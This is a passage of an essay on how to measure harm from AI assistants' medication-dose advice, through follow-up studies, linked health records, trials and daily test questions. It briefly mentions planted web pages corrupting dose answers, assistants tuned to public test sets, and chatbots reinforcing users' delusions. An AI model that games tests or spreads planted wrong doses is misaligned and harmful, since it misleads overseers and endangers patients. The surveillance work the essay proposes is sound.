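Suppose researchers follow up 30,000 dosing conversations and find no serious harm. If the true rate of serious harm is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3 ÷ *n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 30,000 conversations, that is 1 in 10,000, so the researchers could be 95% confident that the true rate is below that.

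Small studies give much weaker bounds. Reiter's *Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs* describes a trial in which 100 patients used a Google medical assistant before an appointment while physicians watched. The physicians stopped none of the sessions, though in three they stepped in with safety information or a minor correction. By the rule of three, up to 3% of such sessions could still need stopping.

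Even an upper bound of 1 serious injury per 10,000 dose questions may not be reassuring. Each day, 40 million people ask ChatGPT a health question. If 1% of them ask about a dose (an invented share), a rate just under the bound would mean almost 40 serious injuries a day, or almost 15,000 a year.

The bound also depends on follow-up finding every injury. If it finds only half, the bound doubles to 1 in 5,000. People who don't reply are a particular worry, because some may be in hospital or dead. 30,000 conversations with 3,000 people also provide less information than conversations with 30,000 different people, since someone who misreads one answer may misread the next.

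A count of zero visits is unlikely. At the American rate of 6.1 emergency visits for medication harm per 1,000 people a year, 30,000 people would make about 15 such visits in a month even if assistants had no effect. Following them for only two days would reduce this to about one, but would miss slow harm, such as liver damage or a seizure after a taper. Doctors would have to judge each case, ideally without knowing whether the assistant's answer was right.

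#### Linking chats to health records

Linked records don't depend on users' memory, and many patients seem willing to share them. *Health data sharing attitudes towards primary and secondary use of data* describes a study in which 1,008 of 1,432 emergency patients who used Facebook or Twitter let researchers compare their posts with their medical records. Getting usable data is harder. *eHealth literacy in emergency care* cites a study of Google searches in which 334 patients were willing to share, but the final sample was 103. At that ratio, a study of 30,000 people would need about 97,000 who were willing to share.

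People who agree to share their conversations will differ from those who refuse. A teenager who asks about mixing Xanax and alcohol is unlikely to agree, so linkage could miss some of the most dangerous questions.

Researchers can also search health records, which doesn't require access to the chats. Reiter describes a Danish study of psychiatric notes from September 2022 to June 2025 that found 38 cases in which chatbot use had caused harm, for example by reinforcing delusions. These cases involved fewer than 0.1% of the psychiatric service's patients. A search like this covers all of a service's patients, but finds a case only if the patient mentioned the chatbot and the doctor wrote it down. It would probably work less well for dosing errors, because emergency doctors have less reason to ask about a single chatbot question than psychiatrists have to ask about long conversations.

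### Comparing places, and randomising people

When a company launches an assistant in some regions before others, researchers can compare how harmful dosing errors change in each. Suppose errors rise from 200 to 230 a month in a region with the new assistant, and from 200 to 210 in one without it. Causes that affect both regions equally, such as a new drug or a bad flu season, can't explain the extra rise of 20.

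Chance alone could easily produce this difference. Counts of about 200 typically vary by about 14, and combining the four counts gives a typical error of 29, which is larger than the effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% change, researchers would need about 3,100 cases in each region in each period. For a 1% change, they would need about 314,000, or about 1.25 million cases in total, and this estimate accounts only for chance variation. The American sample that produced the figure of 6.1 visits per 1,000 contained 96,925 cases over three years.

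A staggered launch is therefore useful mainly for detecting large effects, or errors that a product is especially likely to cause. Its main bias is that people in the comparison region can use other chatbots, and that use may be growing fast. *Trust but Verify* (2026) cites figures showing that two-thirds of American physicians used AI for clinical tasks in 2024, up from 38% a year earlier. Researchers should compare injuries or hospital admissions rather than calls to poison centres.

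A randomised trial avoids most of these problems. *A randomized controlled trial of online symptom searching* describes a Baltimore trial that randomly assigned 300 emergency patients to Google with its health features, Google without them, or no search. The trial with parents and syringes, suggested earlier, could add a search-engine group in the same way.

The size of such a trial depends on the outcome it measures. Detecting a fall in wrong doses from 7% to 5% would take about 2,200 people per group, while detecting a rise in serious harm from 1 to 2 in 10,000 would take about 235,000 per group. Only an AI company could easily run a trial that large, for example by switching on a new dose check for a random half of its users. The company would still need a way to learn who was hurt.

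### Test questions every day

All of these designs take months, but a planted web page or a faulty update can cause an assistant to start telling people the wrong dose within hours. A faster method is to ask live assistants the same questions every day and look for changes in their answers.

Suppose a laboratory asks an assistant 20 questions about each of 300 medicines every day, and 2% of the answers are normally wrong. If the laboratory raised an alarm whenever three answers about a medicine were wrong, chance alone would cause about two false alarms a day. With a threshold of five, there would be about one every three months. A planted table that corrupted 60% of the answers about a medicine would produce about 12 wrong answers, so the laboratory would almost certainly detect it on the first day, even with the higher threshold. Software could ask and check the 6,000 questions a day needed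 for each assistant.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but an assistant may get the same awkward question wrong every day. The laboratory should therefore compare each answer with earlier answers to the same question. It should also save the answer, the sources, the date and the model version. *Optimizing Large Language Models for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance* (2026) reproduces a reporting checklist that already requires researchers to state the version and the dates of their queries.

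Published question sets would be a good start. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) put 222 patient questions to four chatbots, all now old, and doctors judged between 5% and 13% of the answers unsafe. But a company could tune its assistant to a public set, even unintentionally, so the laboratory should keep some questions secret and replace them regularly. It should also test the apps that the public uses, because a version sold to developers may have different instructions or no web search.

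Daily questions can't measure harm, and they miss attacks on anything outside the question set. They are also poor at finding errors that develop over a long conversation like Bowen Wan's, so the laboratory should replay a few such conversations each week.

### Who holds the data, and who pays

AI companies are in the best position to do much of this work because they have the conversations and can analyse them on a large scale. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella cite a study that classified what people asked in more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot but left safety for later work. Reiter complains that companies treat usage data and feedback as commercial secrets, and wants governments to make them report safety problems.

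DeVerna and colleagues argue that the harm is largely invisible because no record exists outside the company. This is slightly too strong, since users can export their own histories, as the donors in the four-country study did. But nobody can export a stranger's conversations, and users who don't suspect the assistant have no reason to check their own. The researchers propose a legal right for users to see their health conversations, a reporting system like the one for medicines, and direct access for independent researchers. They also warn that requiring access may not be enough, because large platforms have complied poorly with similar rules in the European Union.

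*An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), a paper about chatbots and psychosis, proposes adapting Britain's Yellow Card scheme, through which patients and doctors report side effects of medicines. It also suggests secure logs, like an aircraft's flight recorder, that investigators could examine after an incident. Both ideas would suit dosing errors at least as well, since a dose is easier to check than a chatbot's influence on someone's beliefs.

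Privacy is a good reason to limit access, though not to forbid it. For the donated histories, a program on each person's computer removed names and email addresses before upload. Linking chats to records is more intrusive. According to *Harnessing Internet Search Data as a Potential Tool for Medical Diagnosis*, research rules and health privacy law in the United States both apply to studies that do this with consent.

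Some companies already have chats and health records together. *Your errors and the chatbot's errors stack up* (Seugling, 2026) reports that OpenAI can now train ChatGPT on conversations that use a person's connected health records unless the person opts out. If the company can use these conversations to improve its product, it could also invite the same people to join a safety study. It should ask them explicitly, because not opting out isn't informed consent to research.

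The staff time needed varies a great deal. A 15-second question would add ten minutes of work per hour at a poison centre that takes 40 calls an hour, a real burden for a centre that is already overwhelmed. Following up 30,000 people at ten minutes each would take 5,000 hours, or about three full-time staff for a year. A pharmacist who spends five minutes on each conversation could read 1,000 in about 83 hours. Any large AI company could afford all of this, but if it also chose the reviewers and decided what to publish, few people would trust a reassuring result. A levy on the companies, paid to a medicines agency, would be one way to separate funding from control.

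### A minimum programme

A country could start with four things:

1. Poison centres and a fixed group of emergency departments ask everyone with a suspected medication error about AI use, in the same words. To limit the extra work, a busy centre could ask a random one in five.
2. An independent laboratory puts test questions to the main assistants every day and alerts the company and the medicines agency when a dose changes suddenly.
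3. Outside pharmacists review a random sample of dosing conversations each month, with triggers to find more of the errors, and follow up users who consent.
4. Researchers run a randomised trial that compares assistants with search engines and leaflets, and repeat it when the products change substantially.

The first two could begin within months. The pharmacists' review needs either the companies' cooperation or donated conversations, and the trial needs the most planning. Case-control studies could follow once the standard question has produced enough cases.

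The programme should also count benefits. Rutgers Health's *When a pregnant woman accidentally took the wrong medicine* describes a platform that recommended contacting Poison Control after such a mistake. Surveillance that recorded only injuries would leave out people whom an assistant had directed to help in time.

Whoever runs the programme should decide in advance what each result would mean. These criteria seem reasonable:

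| Conclusion | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Assistants increase harm | A trial or a well-designed comparison finds more dosing harm among people who use assistants than among those who use search or leaflets. The whole 95% confidence interval is on the harmful side, and saved conversations show wrong advice before the dose |
| Harm is bounded | The upper end of the confidence interval for serious harm is below a limit published beforehand, such as 1 in 10,000 conversations, and researchers know what happened to nearly everyone |
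| Assistants bring a net benefit | A trial finds less dosing harm overall, including harm from doses that are too low or stopped too early. The whole confidence interval is on the favourable side, and serious harm is also bounded |

A single case, however well documented, would not show an overall increase in harm. A trial that only counted wrong doses would not show a net benefit, because one tenfold overdose of insulin may matter more than ten small errors. If the confidence interval includes both more harm and less, we don't yet know whether AI assistants increase or reduce harm.
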